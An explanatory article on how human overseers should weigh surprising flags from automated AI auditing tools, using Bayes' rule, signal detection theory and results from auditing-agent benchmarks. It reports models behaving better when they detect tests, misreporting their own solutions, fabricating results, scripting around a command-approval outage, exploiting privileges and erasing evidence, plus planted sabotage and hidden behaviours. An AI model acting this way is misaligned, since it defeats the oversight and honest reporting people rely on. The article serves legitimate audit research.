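# How human overseers respond to counterintuitive flags from automated auditing tools

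## What is a counterintuitive flag, and who has to judge it?

Companies that build large AI models, and outside groups that test them, use automated tools to search the models for faults. A flag is a tool's report that a case, a behaviour or an internal feature of a system may be a problem. A human reviewer, or overseer, then dismisses, accepts or investigates the flag. This work is one form of human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. A flag is counterintuitive when it contradicts what the reviewer believed beforehand or concluded from examining the case themselves.

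### A case from a model audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes how the two models were tested before release, contains a clear example. In a simulated exchange that covered many months, the model talked with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. When the user asked it to make major life decisions for them, it declined, and it kept pointing them back to a therapist and to people in their life. Nobody in the conversation mentioned a grader or a test.

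The company also ran an interpretability tool, a program that generates descriptions of a model's internal state. At several points in the conversation, these descriptions included phrases such as "reward-model scoring example" and "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The possibility of a roleplay or a consistency test appeared in the model's visible reasoning only much later, and briefly. A reviewer who had only the transcript would probably have approved the model's conduct.

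The support conversation was a test, so the tool's description was accurate in that respect. But the flag is evidence only about the model's internal representation of the test. It does not establish the worry that the model behaves well because it is being graded and would treat a real dependent user differently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that detecting an evaluation, representing it internally and changing behaviour because of it can vary partly independently.

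There is some direct evidence of changed behaviour in a later model. The LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of the plain version, but in only 7% when an added line identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

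Such a flag may be correct even when the transcripts look normal. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and researchers usually measure it by counting explicit mentions in the model's reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A reviewer who counted mentions would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often.

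If a model recognizes that it is being tested, an audit of it may be worthless. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often stated that it was in a test. That evaluator had the evidence in plain text, whereas nearly all the evidence in the support conversation was in a tool's output.

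### What each kind of tool hands the reviewer

A red-teaming agent is an AI system that probes another AI system to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour, and it produces a transcript. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) mentions one called GOAT, which runs attacks over several steps and adapts its strategy along the way. The reviewer can read the exchange and try to reproduce it. The hard part is judging whether the output is harmful in its context. In one of the paper's examples, a shopping assistant tells a customer that a herbal supplement helps older adults manage blood sugar and blood pressure. Unverified medical claims like this are easy to miss in an otherwise reasonable reply.

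An interpretability tool produces claims about a model's internals. The tool in Anthropic's audit is a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two models trained together. The first takes an activation, the set of numbers a model computes at one point in a text, and describes it in English. The second is trained to rebuild the numbers from that description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) explain in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that training rewards accurate rebuilding. A description can therefore be rewarded without being a faithful account of the model's reasoning, and false statements are common. A reviewer cannot determine whether a given description is false by rereading the transcript.

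An anomaly detector flags cases that differ from a normal pattern or match a suspicious one, and gives each one a score. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI agent tries to complete a harmful side task unnoticed while a second model reads the record of its work and assigns a suspicion score. The agent escapes detection if the score stays below a set threshold. Such a score helps a reviewer decide what to read first, but the reviewer has to go back to the record, or to any reasoning the monitoring model wrote down, to find the reason for it.

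Real pipelines mix these outputs. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model turned its findings into a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed behaviour. A person who receives such a flag sees a number that looks more certain than the written finding about the model's internals on which it is based.

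### The path from detection to decision

After the tool's first output, flags go through triage (a quick first sorting) and investigation before a final decision. The table shows how a flag moves through two documented arrangements: Anthropic's review of model internals, and Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), a system that Park and colleagues built for auditing conversational shopping assistants.

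| Step | Anthropic's review | HAAC |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring software marks transcripts as concerning. An AI investigator then looks for gaps between the model's internal state and its words. | A human auditor probes the assistant, with AI suggestions. An AI detector reads the finished conversation and names the failure type, the turn and the risk level. |
| Triage | An AI model groups the findings into patterns of behaviour. | The auditor confirms or dismisses each flag. |
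| Investigation | People review the groups and the flagged behaviours. | The auditor checks an AI-drafted report against the transcript. Practitioners can open the conversations behind a pattern. |
| Decision | Anthropic judges whether the patterns indicate serious misalignment. | Practitioners responsible for the assistant decide which findings need action. |

In Anthropic's process, people review cases after monitoring software has flagged them and AI has investigated and grouped them. Reviewers never see unflagged cases through this process, and they can miss an odd case within a larger group. Anthropic uses this design because there are too many transcripts to read by hand. Across the whole alignment assessment, the company generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and experts read hundreds. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns in this review, including the one in the support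 conversation, indicated significant misalignment.

In HAAC, an auditor triages every flag and a different person, the practitioner, makes the decision. The auditor held the conversation and remembers it, while the practitioner sees it later as one entry in a summary. When the auditor and the detector disagree, the practitioner sees both judgments. A flag may therefore have several reviewers in succession, each with different information, and one that surprised the auditor may look routine on the practitioner's dashboard.

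Investigation, unlike triage, produces new evidence. For a flag about evaluation awareness, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) lists three checks Anthropic's researchers have used: comparing transcripts from tests with transcripts from real use, pushing the model's internal state towards or away from awareness, and editing prompts to make them more realistic. The tool's measure moved in the expected direction each time. These results support the view that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they don't show what effect that state has on behaviour.

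### Surprise depends on the reviewer

A flag can be new without being counterintuitive. When the software that approves its commands went down, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to run any command added to a text file, so that it could get round future outages, and saved the method for reuse. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic had seen that before, but anyone who opens the script can see what it is for. A flag can also be serious without being counterintuitive. Bazzani and Mossing recall an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised an exploit to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. The interpretability tool labelled the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, which most reviewers would already suspect from the actions themselves. The support conversation contains nothing harmful, but its flag is counterintuitive because it contradicts a careful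 reading.

Whether a flag is counterintuitive therefore depends on who receives it. The flag on the support conversation would surprise a reviewer who had just marked that conversation as a success, but not one who knew that about a third of Mythos 5.1's audit transcripts scored high for evaluation awareness.

A flag can also stop surprising the same reviewer within minutes. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively in its runs. The interpretability tool flagged the passage as fabricated. A reviewer who believed the testing notes would find that flag hard to accept until they noticed that the session had no way to run code.

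peralice's account shows how the surprise can nearly end a review. Fable 5.2 had cheated in almost none of the runs in most environments of a new benchmark, and it seemed "almost unbelievably honest". When the automated grader nevertheless marked some runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them, read the model's explanations and took the flags for bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had misreported its own solutions: the numbers it claimed to have used differed from those in its code, by enough to change what the solution did. The first look had consisted largely of reading the model's own account, and when the flag concerns honesty, that account is the very thing in dispute.

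A study of counterintuitive flags therefore has to record what reviewers believed before they saw the flag, because this can't be inferred from the flag's wording. How much a reviewer should then change that belief depends on how common real problems are and how often the tool errs.

### Four outcomes and what the errors cost

Once the reviewer has decided, there are four possibilities.

| | The flag is right | The flag is false |
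|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | The problem gets attention. | Wrong acceptance |
| Reviewer dismisses | Wrong dismissal | Little is lost beyond reading time. |

A wrong dismissal leaves the fault in place and adds a clean result to the record, which makes the next reviewer overconfident. If the model in the support conversation did behave well only for graders, a reviewer who dismissed the flag would be using its conduct there to predict how it will treat lonely people after release.

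An overseer who accepts a false flag wastes effort and discards sound material. When Anthropic found that some of its computer-use training environments rewarded the model for guessing credentials, it audited every environment in that group and removed the affected ones from future training. The work was worthwhile because the problem was real. The same response to a false flag would have wasted experts' time, discarded good training data, and given the staff involved a reason to ignore the tool next time.

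The table works only if the reviewer has established exactly what the flag claims. Suppose the model did represent the support conversation as graded but would have acted the same way with a real user. A reviewer who accepts the flag and concludes that the model's kindness was a show has drawn a false conclusion from a true report. Investigating further delays the decision and may not provide an answer. Donnelly and colleagues point out that neither asking a model afterwards nor knowing where a prompt came from reveals whether the model noticed a test at the time. Many reviewers of AI systems will never learn which cell of the table their decision belonged in.

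### Three tendencies, and where the evidence comes from

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. It affects experts as well as novices, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey cited in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software for security flaws, distinguishes two kinds of error that the bias causes in people. Errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, include wrong acceptance. Errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the tool did not flag, are not in the table above because there is no flag to judge.

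Algorithm aversion leads people to discount a machine's output, especially after seeing it make a mistake. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes it as a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm has proved better than human judgment.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and care that comes from handling many alerts, most of them unimportant. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar "approval fatigue" in users of AI agents who confirm one request after another until they stop looking closely at what they approve. Fatigue seems to push people towards whichever answer lets the work continue, which means approving the request for users of agents and may well mean dismissing the alarm for reviewers.

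Direct experiments on people who audit frontier models are scarce for practical reasons. Few people do this work, much of the material is confidential, and an experimenter who wants to count wrong dismissals needs cases whose true answer is known. In the study by Park and colleagues, which comes fairly close, 71 auditors probed a shopping assistant with and without AI help. When they had help, they often accepted the detector's assessments and the drafted reports with little change. But a shopping assistant is a simple target, and the flags concerned visible text, so the result applies better to red-teaming transcripts than to claims about a model's internals.

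Medicine, computer security, software engineering and public administration have more reviewers than AI auditing and, often, a way to find out who was right. For example, a biopsy can confirm or refute a marked scan, and a programmer can test whether a warning points to a real bug. The kinds of reactions to surprising alerts found in these fields probably also occur in AI audits, but the percentages probably do not transfer, because they depend on the tool, the workload and how common real problems are. The most important difference for AI audits is that a model may change its behaviour because it is being tested, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance because it is being scanned. Computer security is a closer comparison, since attackers adapt to the detector. AI auditors also have an advantage over radiologists because they can rerun the same case with a single line of the prompt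 changed.

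## How much should a surprising flag change a reviewer's mind?

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much a flag should change a reviewer's mind, given the tool's error rates and the base rate (the share of all cases that have a real problem). It gives a standard for judging whether a reviewer believed a flag too readily or too reluctantly.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a problem are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

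odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the tool flags a real problem, divided by the probability that it flags a harmless case.

Suppose an audit team has 100,000 transcripts and 100 of them contain a real problem. The team's tool catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Before any flag, the odds that a transcript contains a real problem are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, so they become 90 to 999. The tool raises 90 true flags and 999 false ones, which gives the same odds. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

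Many people expect a much higher figure because they confuse the share of problems that the tool flags (90%) with the share of flags that are real problems (8%), a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The flag is still useful, since it raises the probability of a problem about eightyfold, from 0.1% to 8%.

With the same tool and a different base rate, the result changes completely.

| Real problems in 100,000 transcripts | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
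|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

In the plain version of peralice's honeypot test, where Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, a cheating flag from this tool would be right about 98% of the time. In ordinary customer conversations, where such cheating may be very rare, a flag with the same wording would usually be wrong.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

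When problems are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on the tool's false-flag rate than on its ability to catch problems. If the tool in the example caught all 100 problems instead of 90, that share would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it still caught 90 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless cases instead of 1%, the share would rise to 47%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for programs that search computer logs for signs of an attack. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records and has two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the day's records are suspicious. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only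 about 2% would be true.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors, including all the anomaly detectors for which he had results, had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns nearly met the requirement, though he doubted that their test results would hold in real use. He concluded that how well a detector suppresses false alarms limits its usefulness more than how well it recognises attacks. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) still treat this constraint as a main cause of alert fatigue, and cite one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

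The same arithmetic applies to AI audits, but with different inputs from Axelsson's. He assumed his base rate, and he acknowledged that the result depends on what counts as one case. That choice matters for transcripts too. Suppose a tool checks each of the 50 messages in a conversation separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 39% of harmless conversations. With 100 real problems in 100,000 conversations, at most about 1 in 400 flagged conversations would contain a real problem. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1% false-flag rate for both this tool and the one in the first example.

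### What the reviewer's own look is worth

If a reviewer reads a flagged transcript and sees nothing wrong, how much that should count against the flag depends on how often the reviewer would have noticed a real problem.

Suppose half of the real problems and 95% of the harmless cases would look fine to this reviewer. Then 45 of the 90 true flags would look fine, as would about 949 of the 999 false flags. If the reviewer reads a flagged case and finds nothing wrong, the probability of a real problem is therefore 45 out of 994, or about 4.5%. The reading nearly halves the probability but leaves it at 45 times the base rate.

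A reviewer who is better at spotting this kind of fault can be more confident in their own reading. If only 5% of real problems would look fine to them, a clean reading lowers the probability of a real problem to about 0.5%. If real problems look fine as often as harmless cases do, a clean reading has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 8%.

The support conversation in Anthropic's audit is close to that last case, because a model that behaved well only for graders could have produced the same transcript. A reviewer's intuition should count only to the extent that the reviewer would have noticed the problem if there were one.

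Reviewers also have to avoid counting their scepticism twice. The thought "this model doesn't do that sort of thing" is a belief about the base rate, so it belongs in the starting odds. A reviewer who has already set those odds low shouldn't lower them again when the flag feels implausible.

### When two pieces of evidence are independent

The 4.5% figure assumes that real problems look fine to the reviewer equally often whether or not the tool flags them, and that the same is true of harmless cases. Otherwise, the reviewer needs the rates for flagged cases specifically. If the tool catches mostly blatant problems, perhaps only 20% of the real problems it flags look fine, and finding nothing wrong lowers the probability of a real problem to about 2%. If it catches mostly hidden problems and 90% of them look fine, the probability stays close to 8%.

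An independent check can change the reviewer's mind much more than a first reading. If the check comes out positive for 80% of real problems and 4% of harmless cases, a positive result is 20 times as likely for a real problem as for a harmless case. Applied to all 1,089 flags, the check would be positive for 72 true ones and about 40 false ones. A positive result would therefore raise the probability of a real problem from 8% to about 64%, and a negative one would lower it to about 2%. Even after a reading that found nothing, a positive check would raise the probability to about 49%.

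Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a similar example from medicine. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and have a false-positive rate of 1%. A positive judgment from either one, considered by itself, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both are positive and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%.

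The paper is mainly concerned with overlap between the human's evidence and the AI's, measured as the share of the AI's information that the human already has. A person who ignores this overlap treats agreement as fresh confirmation and counts the shared evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect. In the paper's mathematical model, this error can outweigh the benefit of the AI's new information. With moderate overlap and a weak AI, the person makes worse decisions with the advice than without it.

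A tool that reads the same transcript as the reviewer probably relies on much of the same evidence. A tool that reads the model's internal activations probably shares less evidence with the reviewer, so its disagreement is more informative if the tool is reliable. But if two AI investigators both rely on descriptions from the same natural language autoencoder, their agreement adds little, because a false description would mislead both.

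### How people update in practice

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured how much people revise their estimates when an AI contradicts them. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here the AI that gave the advice.) The 377 participants looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave the advice "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates.

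When the AI labeled someone "over 21", participants who had put the probability of that at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8%. The AI gave that label to 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, which would justify raising a 2.5% estimate to only about 7%. Participants who had put the probability between 40% and 50% moved by about 8 points on average, although the same ratio would justify a rise of more than 20. By this measure, people overreacted when the advice contradicted a firm belief and underreacted when they were unsure.

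The Bayesian benchmark is rough, however, because half of the participants received no information about the AI's error rates. Kovach and colleagues point out that without this information there is no single correct Bayesian answer. Participants who saw the rates updated in much the same way. The participants' firm beliefs were also less reliable than they thought. Their first judgments were right 62% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI, so a large shift may have been a sensible correction of overconfidence.

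The participants typically spent about four seconds on a first judgment. An auditor who has studied a transcript for an hour may hold a belief much more firmly. But like the participants, the auditor often won't know the tool's error rates, and can then only work through a range of plausible values. In the worked example, if the false-flag rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the probability that a flag is right ranges from 47% down to about 2%.

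### When is a flag worth investigating?

A reviewer doesn't have to believe a flag to investigate it. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, L the loss that an investigation would avert if it is right, and C the cost of looking. Investigation brings an expected benefit of p × L, so it is worthwhile compared with dismissal when

p × L > C, or equivalently L ÷ C > 1 ÷ p.

When a flag has an 8% chance of marking a real problem, investigating it is worthwhile only if the loss averted would be at least about 12 times the cost of looking, because the team investigates 1,089 flags to find 90 real problems, or about 12 flags for each problem. If a look finds nothing, the probability falls to 4.5%, and looking further is worthwhile only if the loss averted would be at least about 22 times the cost.

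Suppose an investigation takes one day and always finds the truth, a missed fault adds 100 days of later work, and acting on a false flag wastes 10 days. If a flag has an 8% chance of being right, dismissing it wastes about 8 days on average and accepting it immediately wastes about 9, while investigating it takes one. The reviewer should therefore investigate the flag even though it is probably false.

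Doctors face the same three-way choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test and act on the result if it is in between. With the costs in the example, a reviewer should investigate any flag that has a 1% to 90% chance of being right.

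Investigations can miss real problems, which narrows this range. If an investigation would uncover only half of them, L must be twice as large to justify the same effort. An investigation has no value for a decision that no finding could change. Investigating also takes time the reviewer could have spent on other work. A team that can't investigate all 1,089 flags should start with those where an hour of investigation is expected to avert the most loss, so a severe but unlikely fault may come before a probable minor one.

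In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive because most alarms are false, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course.

### Is the reviewer too trusting or too sceptical?

The calculations so far concern a single flag. To judge a reviewer over many flags, researchers use signal detection theory, which assumes that each case leaves an impression of some strength and that real problems leave stronger impressions than harmless cases on average, with some overlap. The theory separates two parts of performance. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells real problems from harmless cases. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the reviewer calls the case a problem.

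Suppose three reviewers each judge 100 true flags and 100 false ones. Accepting a true flag is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90 | 40 | 75% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Balanced | 78 | 22 | 78% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sceptical | 60 | 10 | 75% | 1.5 | +0.5 |

The last two columns are calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity is d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), and the criterion is c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]. A negative c means the reviewer accepts flags on weaker evidence.

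The trusting and the sceptical reviewer have the same accuracy, but the trusting one wrongly dismisses 10 true flags and the sceptical one 40. An employer who looked only at accuracy could not tell them apart. Accuracy is even more misleading when most flags are false. In the worked example, a reviewer who dismissed all 1,089 flags without reading them would be right 92% of the time and would miss every problem the tool had found.

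The best criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on the share of flags that are right. If a missed fault loses 100 days and a wrong acceptance loses 10, the trusting reviewer loses 1,400 days to mistakes on these 200 flags and the sceptical reviewer loses 4,100. On the 90 true and 999 false flags of the worked example, the sceptical reviewer would do slightly better, losing about 4,600 days to the trusting reviewer's 4,900. A reviewer who moves to an audit with a different base rate may need to become more or less demanding, even if their skill stays the same.

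*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied this theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but received no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but participants who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same criterion as those who worked alone. People with more knowledge of the task were better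 at telling the cases apart, but their criterion was no different.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, though it wasn't necessarily harmful. People who worked alone were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations moved those who received them towards a neutral criterion. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which a word puzzle doesn't establish. AI overseers can shift in the other direction. In one test in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), their accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because they rejected more correct work, while their sensitivity held steady.

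A test of how much evidence a reviewer needs before accepting a flag has to include both true and false flags. If every flag were true, a reviewer who accepted everything would get a perfect score.

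## How reliable are the tools that raise flags about AI systems?

To apply Bayes' rule to a flag, a reviewer needs to know how often the tool flags real problems and how often it flags harmless cases. For tools that audit AI models, researchers have measured the detection rate mostly on models in which they planted a fault themselves. They have measured the false-alarm rate much less often, and companies that describe audits of their own frontier models rarely report what share of flags were right.

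### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent is a language model with instructions, tools and access to a second model, the target. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent instructed to find a hidden behaviour in the target. It can talk to the target and change the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The researchers can also give the agent one extra tool, such as a readout of the target's internal features. The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then has to narrow its findings to ten guesses. Another model checks whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. In a real audit nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a person has to judge the guesses.

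Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses an auditor model and a judge model to test a target model. The auditor starts from a short instruction about what to look for. It invents a scenario and simulates everything in it except the target, including the user and the results of any commands the target runs. The judge then scores the transcript, by default from 1 to 10. The transcript shows what the target actually said and did, but in a situation the auditor made up.

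### Anthropic's agents of July 2025

Researchers can test an auditor with an auditing game, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask the auditor to find it. In one such game, three out of four human teams found the model's hidden goal. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh any number of times.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents. One of them, the investigator, played the same game as the human teams and found the hidden goal in 13% of its runs. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

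With rates this low, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal of this kind. Even if the agent never reports a hidden goal in a model that has none, one run that finds nothing should lower that estimate only to about 47%, and a pooled search that finds nothing should lower it only to about 37%.

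The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it brought out seven of ten planted behaviours. A person then had to read the many possibly concerning transcripts it produced, and the seven-of-ten figure doesn't measure how much of that reading was wasted.

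Anthropic warns that its researchers also used the hidden-goal game to develop the investigator, which may have inflated its score. Planted faults may also differ from those that arise by accident. The agents sometimes fail where a person wouldn't, such as by losing track of a long investigation.

### What AuditBench found

Sheshadri and colleagues built a wider test with 56 target models. They made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 planted behaviours, which range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

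Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which a model that was really hiding something would not do. In a summary from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues put the confession rate at about 51% for models trained on documents. They therefore trained all the models not to confess. The weaker of their two methods used example answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger one also penalised confessions, and it reduced the document-trained models' confession rate to about 2%.

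The table shows how often the planted behaviour was among the agent's ten guesses.

| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
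| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful techniques take the target out of its usual role. In text completion it continues raw text, in user sampling it writes the user's message, and in prefilling it continues a reply that the agent has started. These techniques helped only when a second model wrote a large and varied batch of prompts. On its own, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

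Interpretability tools helped mainly with easy targets. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on those with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. On demonstration-trained models with the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. But in Anthropic's hidden-goal game, interpretability tools and a search of the training data had been key to success. A tool's performance on one kind of target doesn't reliably predict its performance on another, and nobody knows which kind a future frontier model will resemble.

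Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces good evidence without helping the agent that uses it succeed. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering, which changes a model's internal activations to push its answers in some direction, produced false confessions of misalignment, which the agents pursued. In another case, Petri's summaries correctly described the planted behaviour, a model growing increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents misread it as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

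The list a reviewer would receive is less accurate than these success rates suggest. If each successful list contains one correct guess, only about 6% of the best agent's guesses name the planted behaviour, and under 4% of the default agent's do. Some of the other guesses may describe real quirks of the original Llama model, which the researchers did not remove. A bigger limitation is that all 56 targets had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would make a convincing case against a clean model. Without that rate, a reviewer can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

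### The auditor's materials can change the result

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on coding tasks and varied the material they gave the auditor. Some auditors received nothing extra. Others received a real codebase as inspiration, because earlier research had found that this makes scenarios more realistic. A third group received transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. The table shows average scores for one of the behaviours studied, reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. A panel of three judge models scored the audits on a scale where 10 is the worst, and nearly every average comes from 20 audits.

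| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

All the results in the last row are for the same target, auditor and behaviour. But a reviewer who saw only the codebase result would conclude that Grok 4.5 hardly ever cheats, while one who saw only the result with transcripts would conclude that it cheats almost whenever it can.

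The transcripts came with the benchmark's abstract, and most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, so the transcripts were probably not the main cause. The abstract may have shown the auditor what kind of task would tempt the target. The codebase may have lowered the scores by limiting the auditor's inventiveness, or the targets may have behaved better because the scenarios were more realistic. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

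The effect was also unpredictable. When the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, though a library of codebases still lowered them for three of the four pairs. Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests. The judges also added some noise. Their agreement on behaviour scores was between 0.63 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

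A single surprising transcript from such an audit shows that the model behaved this way once, in this scenario. Neither that transcript nor a high average score from one set-up shows how often the model would do so elsewhere. The error rates a reviewer puts into Bayes' rule also come from one combination of auditor, target and materials. A reviewer who doesn't know what the auditor was given can't tell whether the published rates apply to the result at hand. This is true of surprisingly clean results as well as alarming ones.

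### A blind test of a whole audit

The studies above test agents working alone, but in practice a person reads some of the output. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested agents and a human reviewer together at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign models. A lightweight version of the company's usual audit produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, without knowing how each had been trained.

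Bowman classified all five models correctly. The automated agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage. The averages hid this evidence because all five models, including the benign ones, often misbehaved in milder ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. He found many of the incriminating examples through a score for bizarre behaviour, which doesn't measure sabotage.

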